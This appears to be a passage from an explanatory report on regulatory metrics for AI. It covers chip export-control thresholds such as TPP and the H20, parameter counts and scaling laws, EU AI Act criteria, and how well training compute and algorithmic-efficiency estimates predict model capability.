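TPP = 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992

The rule restricted any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also introduced *performance density*, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The A100 measures 826 square millimetres, so its density is 4,992 / 826 ≈ 6.0. A chip with a density of at least 5.92 needed a licence even if its TPP was as low as 1,600. Without this test, a manufacturer could have split one powerful processor into several smaller ones, each below 4,800, for the customer to join together.

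A lower band covered chips just below these limits, and exporters had to notify the government before selling them to China. The band began at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. The table compares Nvidia's main data-centre chips, with both bandwidths in gigabytes per second.

| Chip | TPP | Density | Chip-to-chip bandwidth | Memory bandwidth | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
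|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,000 | restricted | restricted |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,000 | allowed | restricted |
| H100 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 | restricted | restricted |
| H800 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 | allowed | restricted |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 | allowed | allowed |

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market after the second rule. Its TPP is 1.3% below 2,400 and its density is 9% below 3.2, so it avoided even the notification requirement. The chip's specifications reflect the rule's limits, just as the weights of Japanese cars clustered at regulatory thresholds.

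The 2023 rule also covered a consumer product, as the MTOPS limit had in 1999. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, has a TPP of about 5,300. Nvidia responded with a version for China, the RTX 4090 D, which has a TPP of about 4,700.

### Why the H20 suited inference

The H20 has only 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, but it can read its memory about 19% faster. When a language model answers a single user, memory speed matters more. To produce each token, the chip has to read every active parameter from memory and then perform about two operations with it. Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters of 8 bits each, or 70 gigabytes in all. For each token, an H20 needs

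70 / 4,000 = 0.0175 seconds to read the parameters, and
(2 × 70 × 10⁹) / (296 × 10¹²) ≈ 0.0005 seconds for the arithmetic

It spends almost all its time reading from memory and produces at most about 57 tokens per second. The H100 takes 0.021 seconds to read the same parameters, so it produces only about 48 tokens per second, and its much faster arithmetic hardly helps.

The H20 loses this advantage when it serves many users together, because the chip can read each parameter once for all of them, but the arithmetic grows with every user. In this example, arithmetic takes as long as reading when an H20 serves about 37 users or an H100 serves about 295. The calculation leaves out the separate memory that each conversation needs. Reading that memory makes bandwidth more important again.

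During training, a chip processes many tokens at once, so its arithmetic speed usually limits how fast the work gets done. A developer would need 6.7 H20s to match one H100's peak speed. At rated power, which is 400 watts for an H20 and 700 watts for an H100, the H20s would use about 3.8 times as much electricity. TPP was therefore a reasonable guide to a chip's value for training but a poor one for inference.

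The Commerce Department added memory bandwidth to the rules in December 2024, when it restricted the fast memory that manufacturers place beside AI processors. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched the H20's memory or chip-to-chip bandwidth. Nvidia recorded a loss of about $4.5 billion, mainly on unsold stock and purchase commitments. That summer the administration agreed to license the H20 in return for 15% of the revenue.

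### The 2026 rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on 15 January, then relaxed the policy. Officials consider applications to sell certain chips to China case by case, where before they would normally have refused them. A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

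The rule names two chips that meet these limits, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The H200 has the same arithmetic performance as the H100 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second, both just below the new limits. This time officials fitted the limits to existing products, as they had when limits were set in MTOPS.

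Several conditions address weaknesses in a limit on single chips. An independent American laboratory has to test a sample of the chips, so officials don't have to rely on the manufacturer's figures. TPP measures the speed of one chip, and a buyer can make up for slow chips by ordering more, much as buyers in the 1990s built clusters. The conditions therefore bar a supplier from sending China more than half as many units of a product as it has shipped to American customers.

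The government had tried to limit total quantities before. Its AI diffusion rule of January 2025 would have capped many countries at a combined TPP of 790 million through 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. But in May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule's new requirements, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. The law firm adds that under an older requirement, exporters still need a licence to supply a company headquartered in China, even if the chips go to another country, and that the bureau confirmed this in May 2026.

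A Chinese company could still use restricted chips remotely by renting time on ones that someone else owned. On 16 November 2026 the bureau issued a rule against this practice. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that data centres and chip exporters must investigate who owns or controls their customers. Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need new licences, because the Commerce Secretary sees a higher risk that buyers there will pass the chips on. Companies with sales in progress have 90 days to get the licences.

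*U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore suspected of selling Chinese firms remote access to AI chips. A better performance metric would not have prevented such sales, because customers can use the most powerful chips without importing any.

### What the limits cost buyers

Chinese buyers lost little performance under the 2022 rule. The A800 had a third less chip-to-chip bandwidth than the A100, and the H800 had 56% less than the H100, but both matched the originals' speed on the arithmetic that matters for AI. DeepSeek trained V3, the model on which it based R1, on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units (about 15%) for communication, though some of that overhead would have arisen with H100s too. The criticism that Nvidia simply designed around the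 metric is largely right for this rule.

The 2023 rule was more effective. Nvidia designed around it as well, but the resulting chip, the H20, had 85% less arithmetic speed than the H100. A developer who trained models on H20s would have paid for many more chips and far more electricity. But that reduction doesn't measure how much Chinese developers lost, since some already had H800s, others could rent chips abroad, and those who wanted the H20 for inference might have lost nothing.

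The government had raised the MTOPS limit mainly because ordinary computers kept exceeding it, and each increase allowed exports of more powerful machines. In 2023 and 2025 it tightened the rules on AI chips because Nvidia had found something the rules did not measure. Those revisions reduced what Chinese companies could legally buy, at least for a time. Under the 2026 policy, a company that obtains a licence for the H200 gets a chip with 6.7 times the arithmetic speed of the H20. It is still behind customers elsewhere, who can buy Nvidia's newer B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000, more than twice the H200's.

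## Parameter counts

The parameter count was the first widely quoted measure of AI models. OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 had 1.5 billion parameters, and its GPT-3 of 2020 had 175 billion. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a yearly survey of the field, introduced GPT-3 by its parameter count. GPT-3 could do tasks after seeing a few examples or none, which GPT-2 mostly could not. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) records that participants at a workshop found it remarkable that these abilities came merely from a larger model and more data. Several expected the trend to continue in much larger models.

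OpenAI trained eight versions of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). Average accuracy on 42 benchmarks rose with parameter count. But training a version with ten times the parameters also took about ten times the compute, so the comparison could not separate the effect of parameters from the effect of compute.

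Other developers also trained on about 300 billion tokens. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) lists five of the largest models of the time, with 137 to 530 billion parameters. Ranking the five by parameter count gives the same order as ranking them by training compute, so parameter count, the simpler number, seemed good enough.

### What the first scaling laws seemed to say

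In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had given the trend a mathematical form. They trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that, when data and training time were not holding a model back, its loss followed

L = (K / N)^0.076

where N is the number of parameters and K is a constant. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076) ≈ 0.95, a reduction of 5%. A hundredfold increase lowers it by about 30%. The shape of the network hardly mattered. The researchers could change the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 with little effect on the loss, so one number seemed to describe a model well.

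They also worked out how a developer should divide a compute budget C between parameters and training tokens D:

N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27

Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models learned more from each token. They therefore recommended training very large models and stopping well before the models had learned all they could. Under their recommendation, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model about 5.4 times larger but use only 1.9 times as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this split looks odd at first, because loss fell slightly faster with more data than with more parameters.

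"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) reported that returns would diminish if developers increased the number of parameters but kept the amount of training data fixed. For the next two years, developers built larger models but trained them on roughly the same amount of data.

### Chinchilla

Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, tested the advice with more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters. In one set of experiments they fixed the compute, trained models of different sizes with it and looked for the size with the lowest loss. They also fitted a formula to all their results:

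L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for too little training. Since C ≈ 6ND, doubling N with the same compute means halving D. The best split is the one where any further change would increase one penalty by more than it reduced the other, which gives

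N ∝ C^(β/(α+β))

If α and β are equal, the exponent is 0.5, and parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate. The researchers' three methods gave exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, compared with 0.73 in the earlier work.

Hoffmann and colleagues trace part of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, which sets how much the parameters change at each training step. Developers normally lower it gradually during training. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model and measured some of the losses partway through training, before the rate had come down. Those losses were higher than they would have been in shorter runs with schedules set to match. Many of Kaplan and colleagues' models were also small, with under 100 million parameters.

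DeepMind's largest model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The new results implied that a model of 40 to 70 billion parameters would have made better use of the same compute. DeepMind therefore trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where guessing scores 25%, Chinchilla got 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four.

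This was the only matched pair at full scale, and DeepMind had also changed the training algorithm and slightly changed how the model splits text into tokens, so some of the gain may have come from those changes. But the smaller experiments supported the same conclusion, and *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) notes that other researchers have replicated the finding that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate.

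Chinchilla had 20 training tokens per parameter. If every developer had adopted that ratio, parameter count would have remained a good proxy for compute, because

C ≈ 6 × N × 20N = 120N²

Developers soon trained models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. If they had kept to that ratio, a model with ten times the parameters would always have used a hundred times the compute.

### Small models trained for longer

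Chinchilla's ratio gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute, but it doesn't account for the cost of running the model. A firm with many users may prefer a smaller model that costs more to train and less to run. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta deliberately trained its smaller models for much longer than the compute-optimal point. The 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models were still improving after up to 15 trillion tokens, according to *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025).

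The formula for training compute shows the difference between GPT-3 and Llama 3 8B:

GPT-3: 6 × (175 × 10^9) × (300 × 10^9) ≈ 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP

Llama 3 8B: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

Llama 3 8B has less than a twentieth of GPT-3's parameters but used 2.3 times as much training compute. At 20 training tokens per parameter, Meta could have used the same compute to train a model of about 77 billion parameters, which would have needed nearly ten times as much arithmetic per token it produced.

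| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute (6ND) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10^23 | 43.9% |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10^23 | 60.0% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10^23 | 67.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 | 7.2 × 10^23 | 69.4% |

The smallest model has the highest score. Gopher and Chinchilla used the same compute by DeepMind's more detailed count. The comparison somewhat favors Llama, because Meta reports the score after post-training, in which its 405-billion-parameter model helped improve the smaller ones. Meta could also draw on four more years of progress in methods and data than OpenAI could.

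Parameter count still ranks models within a family, as clock speed did, but it is unreliable across families. In Meta's comparison, the Llama 3 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters score 69.4%, 83.6% and 87.3%. Two other small models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, score 11 points apart, and Nemotron 4, with 340 billion parameters, scores a point below the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.

### Total and active parameters

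A mixture-of-experts model has two parameter counts: the total and the number used for each token. In most layers of DeepSeek-V3, 256 small blocks, called *experts*, replace one large block of the network, and an additional shared expert processes every token. Each expert has about 44 million parameters. For each token, a routing step scores the 256 experts, sends the token only to the few with the highest scores, and adds their outputs, weighted by score.

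The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 671 billion parameters in total, 37 billion active for each token, and 14.8 trillion training tokens. The two counts lead to very different estimates of compute:

Active: 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Total: 6 × (671 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP

The compute estimate from active parameters is a third of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and the estimate from total parameters is six times the threshold. Only the active parameters belong in the formula.

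DeepSeek's hardware figures confirm this. Pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours on H800s, or about 9.6 × 10^9 chip-seconds. Calculating from the active parameter count, this means each chip averaged about 340 trillion operations per second, roughly a third of its peak with 16-bit numbers. The total count would require an average of 6,200 trillion, about three times the chip's peak even with 8-bit numbers.

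DeepSeek-V3 has more total parameters than Llama 3.1 405B but only about half as many active parameters as Llama 3 70B has in total. DeepSeek reports that it performed about as well as GPT-4o, one of the leading closed models of 2024, which a buyer could not have predicted from either count. Its mixture-of-experts design also lets a developer raise the total with little extra computation. Google's Switch Transformer, for example, reached 1.7 trillion parameters in 2021, six times as many as Gopher.

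### Capability per parameter

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, tried to measure how much capability developers get from each parameter. They define a model's *capability density* as

ρ = N̂ / N

N is the model's actual parameter count, and N̂ is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same score. A 4-billion-parameter model that performs like a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3. To find N̂, the researchers trained small reference models of up to 0.8 billion parameters and fitted a curve linking size to loss. They used larger public models to link loss to benchmark scores, then worked backward from a model's score to N̂.

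Among 29 open models, the highest density, or capability per parameter, doubled about every 3.3 months. For example, MiniCPM-1-2.4B came out four months after Mistral 7B and matched it with about a third of the parameters. The published version of the study covers 51 models up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* (Tsinghua University). At that rate, the number of parameters needed for a given score falls to about one-eleventh in a year.

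In *Small models, big threats*, RAND researcher Puri (2026) found a similar rate by a simpler method. He collected average scores on six benchmarks for more than 5,000 open models. For each date, he took the models that beat a given score and found the 25th percentile of their sizes. For an average score of 35%, that size fell about tenfold in a year.

Puri cautions that many people suspect developers of fitting models to the benchmarks, which would raise scores without making the models more useful. He found similar trends on each of the six tests, but developers could have fitted their models to all of them. Xiao and colleagues also used popular public benchmarks, so the agreement between the two studies does little to rule this out. Some members of Xiao's team work for ModelBest, which develops the MiniCPM models.

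A higher density also doesn't always mean a better method. Xiao and colleagues compare every model with a reference trained on 1 trillion tokens, so a model trained on 15 trillion gets a higher density partly because its developer spent more compute on it. Density measures what a user gains from a small model, but it overstates how much less compute the model took to train.

Knowledge of obscure facts has not followed this trend. For *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote 1,400 questions about facts such as the founding years of institutions and the specialities of little-known researchers. A model cannot reason its way to these answers, so it has to store them. Specifying a year between 1500 and 2025 takes about 9 bits, and earlier research suggests that models store 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter.

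Across 93 open models, the logarithm of total parameter count accounted for 91% of the variation in accuracy. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, although the densing law implies a gain of about 1.3 percentage points a month. In mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted factual knowledge better than active parameters did.

The leading closed developers no longer disclose parameter counts, so Li also used the relationship in reverse, to estimate the size of their models from the models' factual recall. His first version put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* found that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, and that the code raised negative scores to zero, which favoured small models. Correcting both problems cut the estimate to about 1.5 trillion, but the two reviewers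 do not trust that figure either. Li conceded that the method could not reliably size closed models. The finding that factual recall at a given model size had not improved over time held up in all the reviewers' checks.

### Memory and running cost

Parameter count is still a good guide to the hardware a model needs. A computer has to store every parameter, and each takes two bytes at 16 bits. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) puts DeepSeek-V3 at about 1,250 gigabytes, which requires many chips working together. Llama 3 8B takes 16 gigabytes, or 4 with each parameter compressed to 4 bits. Puri treats 30 billion parameters as the rough limit for low-cost hardware.

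The cost of running a model depends more on its active parameter count than on its total. At two operations per active parameter, each token takes 350 billion operations for GPT-3, 74 billion for DeepSeek-V3 and 16 billion for Llama 3 8B. Reading parameters from memory adds to the cost. When many people use a mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek-V3 at once, their tokens go to different experts, so the chips have to read far more than the 37 billion parameters active for each token.

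These uses can matter more to a regulator than ranking models does. Parameter count gives a fair idea of who could download a model and run it privately, even though it is a poor guide to how dangerous the model would be.

### Parameters in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act still refers to parameters in several places. Recital 98, part of the explanatory text before the Act's articles, covers what makes a model general-purpose. As the European Commission quotes it, models with "at least a billion of parameters" should count as general if they were trained using self-supervision on a large amount of data, though the recital gives no figure for how much.

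In its guidelines, the Commission replaced this with its indicative threshold of 10^23 FLOP. The European Commission explains that this is what developers typically use to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large dataset. By the formula, such a model would need

10^23 / (6 × 10^9) ≈ 17 trillion tokens

That is more training data than Meta used for Llama 3 8B and over 800 times the amount given by Chinchilla's ratio. The two criteria can therefore produce different results. A one-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens uses 6 × 10^21 FLOP, so it meets the recital's parameter figure but is far below the guidelines' threshold. The change still corrected the main fault of parameter count, because compute combines model size with the amount of data. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* makes this point about compute.

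Parameter counts also matter for the most advanced models, which the Act classes as posing *systemic risk*. Under *Article 51*, the European Commission can decide to place a model in this class, using the criteria in Annex XIII. In the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the number of parameters is the first criterion listed, before the quality or size of the dataset and training compute. The criterion does not distinguish between total and active parameters, which differ by a factor of 18 for DeepSeek-V3.

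Parameter count doesn't have to track capability as closely when it is one criterion among several as when it is a fixed threshold. The European Commission's *Recital 111* requires thresholds to be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk, a standard that parameter count alone could not meet. It can still help officials interpret the other criteria. Officials can also obtain unpublished counts. According to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*, a law firm's summary, developers must record the number of parameters in their technical documentation and give it to the authorities on request, with some exceptions for open-source models.

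## How well training compute predicts what a model can do

There is strong experimental evidence that training compute predicts a model's loss. Researchers have measured loss over many orders of magnitude of compute, and it falls smoothly as compute grows. But these measurements don't directly predict what the model can do, which is what a regulator wants to know.

### From compute to loss to test scores

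If a developer divides compute well between parameters and data, the loss above its unavoidable minimum follows

L = A × C^(−α)

where C is training compute and A and α are constants. With the values from the Chinchilla experiments, halving L takes roughly 90 times as much compute, according to Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*.

To answer a test question, a model usually has to get a whole series of tokens right. If the unavoidable loss is negligible, the probability of getting one token right is about e^(−L). For an answer of T tokens, with each token treated as independent, the accuracy is

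(e^(−L))^T = e^(−LT)

Suppose LT is 4 for a model on some test, so the model gets about 2% of the answers right. Each 90-fold increase in compute halves LT, so five such increases raise accuracy to 14%, 37%, 61%, 78% and then 88%. The third increase adds 24 percentage points, but the fifth adds only 10.

The S-shape also appears in practice, even though real answers are not chains of independent tokens. Fogelson and colleagues cite studies that found it on MMLU and other benchmarks. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks AI trends, combined many benchmarks into one index and found that it rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. This is good evidence for compute as a proxy for capability, at least on average.

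The S-shape can also make compute look less important than it is. A model that scores 99% makes half as many errors as one that scores 98%, and by the formula it needed 90 times the compute. That difference matters little to a user who checks each short answer, but it matters much more in long tasks, where a single error can spoil the result.

### 809 models on one benchmark

Scaling experiments change little except scale, whereas a regulator has to compare models from many developers. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated each model's compute as 6ND and compared it with the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, corrected for guessing. Their regression has the form

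ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + β × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + model

Here y is the score, and the left side is its *log-odds*, which turns the S-curve into a straight line. The period term captures improvements that all developers shared, the developer term captures each firm's own advantage, and the model term captures whatever remains.

The estimate of β was 0.79, so ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.2. A score of 30% would rise to about 49%, and a score of 85% to about 93%.

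The other terms can be converted into compute. A term that adds δ to the log-odds is worth a factor of 10^(δ/β). Shared progress between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024, added 0.69:

10^(0.69 / 0.79) ≈ 7.5

A developer in the first period would therefore have needed 7.5 times as much compute to match a typical model of the last period. Developers differed even more. Microsoft got the most out of its compute, 60.5 times as much as small developers did, while DeepSeek got only 2.3 times as much. The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic are too imprecise to tell them apart from small developers. Models from the same developer also varied widely, and after allowing for compute and release period, one at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th.

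Across all 809 models, compute accounts for only 32% of the variation in scores. About 47% is specific to individual models and would remain unexplained even if a regulator knew a model's compute, release period and developer. Among models from the ten major developers, compute accounts for 45%.

Mertens and colleagues found a much larger role for compute at the frontier. The best model of the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, with a score of 30.2%, and the best of the last was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, with 84.6%. Training compute rose about 5,000-fold between them, from 10^23.9 to 10^27.6 FLOP. By the regression, this adds

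0.79 × 3.7 ≈ 2.9

to the log-odds, more than the actual gain of 2.5. Shared progress added 0.7 and the difference between the two developers 0.3, but GPT-4.5 got less out of its compute than the regression predicted, which took away 1.3. The share of the top score that the regression attributes to compute rose from 77% for Llama 2 to 88% for GPT-4.5. This is the basis for the paper's claim that compute accounts for 80–90% of performance at the frontier.

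The 80–90% figure divides up the scores of two models, using a slope fitted to all 809. It does not measure how accurately compute ranks frontier models. Among the major developers' models, the slope was only 0.47 for the half that used the most compute, which would reduce compute's contribution to about 1.7 of the 2.5.

The compute figure for GPT-4.5 is also an outsider's estimate, and it looks too high, because 100,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed would need about three years to perform 10^27.6 operations. If the true figure were a tenth as large, compute would contribute 2.1. Compute is still the largest factor after either correction alone, and the researchers reached the same conclusion when they left out every model whose compute figure came from that source.

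Below the frontier, the compute needed for a given score fell quickly. Google's Flan-UL2 scored above 15% with 10^23.1 FLOP, and Nvidia's Minitron 4B later did so with 10^21.4, a 50-fold reduction. The reduction was almost 8,000-fold when small developers were included. That larger figure depends on the most efficient model among hundreds, so it could be much too high if the developer had tuned that model to the test or the researchers had underestimated its compute.

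The study's main analysis excludes ten reasoning models because the data did not record how much compute they used to answer. When the researchers added these models back, frontier progress depended less on training compute, though it remained the largest factor. Reasoning models have since become standard at the frontier, so the results may overstate what training compute contributes now.

More recent data gives the proxy some support. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026. For each amount of pre-training compute, they estimated a score that only the best models exceed. They fitted this boundary to earlier models, then checked how many later ones stayed below it. The error was under 2% on four of six benchmarks, but in mathematics the boundary kept rising.

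The stable boundary and the 50-fold fall in the compute needed for a score can both be right, because the two studies measure different things. A few unusually efficient models have little effect on a boundary that allows for some exceptions, but they entirely determine the least compute that any model needed to reach the score. Pre-training compute may therefore indicate fairly well what good developers usually achieve, but a particular model could still do much better.

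### How fast compute requirements fall

*Algorithmic efficiency* rises when developers can reach the same result with less compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) produced the best-known estimate by studying 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the pre-training compute needed to predict text equally well halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites both this estimate and a similar one for image recognition, where the compute needed halved every nine months.

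A halving time of 8.4 months means that compute requirements fall by a factor of 2^(12/8.4) ≈ 2.7 each year. The 7.5-fold gain on MMLU-Pro took about 20 months between the midpoints of the first and last periods, or roughly 3.5-fold a year. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold a year, and *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) gives three- to sixfold.

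Similar estimates of algorithmic progress can measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from February 2026, begins with three estimates that imply halving times of eight, six and seven and a half months. The first concerns training compute, and the second is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The third comes from *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), which studied the cost of running models. It found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year, and attributed about threefold to better algorithms after accounting for cheaper hardware and competition.

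Some recent estimates of algorithmic progress are much higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of tenfold a year when post-training is included, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates about 60-fold, which means the compute needed to reach a given capability halves about every two months. Its estimate is a subjectively weighted average of trends in the least compute any model has used to reach each level on a capability index.

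That method depends heavily on a few data points, because only a handful of models set a record at each level. Epoch AI notes that such trend lines have sometimes given absurd rates, such as 30,000-fold a year. One of Epoch's statistical models used all the data, but was based on the assumption that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time. A critic calculated that this assumption could have made the estimated growth rate as much as nine times too high. Tuning models to benchmarks can also inflate these rates, as it can inflate capability density.

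OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on the MMLU benchmark. From this and similar cases, Epoch AI estimates that the compute efficiency of training improves two- to fivefold a year.

### Gains that depend on scale

Most of these estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by retraining older designs with and without particular improvements.

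The main comparison was between the transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, and the LSTM, which it replaced. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read, whereas a transformer can look back directly at each earlier token. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one, so the transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run.

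Other improvements, such as a better training algorithm, saved about the same proportion of compute at every scale. According to Tadepalli's summary, when the researchers extended their results to frontier compute, the improvements they studied gave a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Changes that help more at larger scale contributed a factor of about 2,700, and everything else contributed a factor of only 2.6. Most of the gain came from the move to transformers and the better balance between parameters and data that the Chinchilla experiments recommended.

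On this account, much of the measured progress came from developers finding a few methods that work better at scale and then continuing to scale, rather than from a steady supply of new inventions. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports the resulting rates of progress as 1.5-fold a year for small training runs and 2.5-fold a year at the frontier.

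According to Epoch AI, the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, and less than 10^17 for LSTMs, but their conclusions are extrapolated to 10^23. The experiments also leave out better data and post-training. Epoch argues that data must explain a good part of the progress. Efficiency gains of tenfold a year would compound to a millionfold over the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two models' designs do not differ enough to account for that. Developers have also spent billions of dollars on choosing, cleaning and generating training data.

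Gundlach and colleagues found the smallest gains in small training runs, yet small models have improved a lot in practice. Better data could also explain that improvement. A developer can train a small model on material that a larger model has written or selected, a method their experiments did not test.

### What happens to a fixed line

If the compute needed for a given result halves every h months, then after t months a result that once took C₀ takes

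C = C₀ × 2^(−t/h)

With a halving time of 8.4 months, a result that took 10^25 FLOP would three years later take

10^25 × 2^(−36/8.4) ≈ 5 × 10^23 FLOP

That is about a twentieth of the original amount, and less than Meta used for Llama 3 8B. By the same calculation, a developer that still used 10^25 FLOP would get a model as capable as one that previously required about 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The table gives results for other rates.

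| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Compute after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, part that does not depend on scale | Text prediction | 1.09-fold | 7.7 × 10^24 |
| Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, all changes | Text prediction at frontier scale | 2.2-fold | 9 × 10^23 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Text prediction | 2.7-fold | 5 × 10^23 |
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro, shared progress only | 3.5-fold | 2 × 10^23 |
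| Epoch AI, best guess | Capability, including post-training | 10-fold | 1 × 10^22 |
| MIRI | Least compute to reach an index score | 60-fold | 5 × 10^19 |

The last figure is hard to believe, because a single A100 running at top speed could perform that many operations in less than two days. A 60-fold rate may describe how quickly developers catch up soon after someone first reaches a level, but it is unlikely to continue for three years. Without that row and the first, which deliberately leaves out most of the progress, the estimates imply that the compute needed falls by a factor of 11 to 1,000 in three years.

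If regulators knew how fast the compute needed for a given capability was falling, they could lower the threshold on a schedule. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) says they would have to do this to keep dangerous models above the threshold. It adds that control through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train such a model. But a schedule is difficult to set when credible estimates differ this much, and it would correct only for the same kind of training needing less compute. Developers have also found ways to improve models that add little or nothing to the training compute total.

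### Capability that the total leaves out

In *reasoning training*, a model practises on problems whose answers can be checked, and the training reinforces the steps that led to correct answers. The model learns to work through a problem at length before it replies. In an article written with staff of Google DeepMind, Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model probably built on it and set to reason at length. The score rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 50% to 95% on hard mathematics problems. Epoch estimates that the reasoning training took less than 10% of the compute that OpenAI used to pre-train GPT-4o.

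This is unusual, judging by the slope that Mertens and colleagues found for MMLU-Pro. On that slope, 10% more training compute would raise a score of 48% to less than 49%, and reaching 77% would take about 43 times as much. GPQA Diamond is a different test, so this estimate is good only to an order of magnitude. o1-high also used more compute for each answer, and OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model.

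DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an experimental reasoning model, is a similar case with better-documented compute. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 10% to 71% during reasoning training, which used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training the base model.

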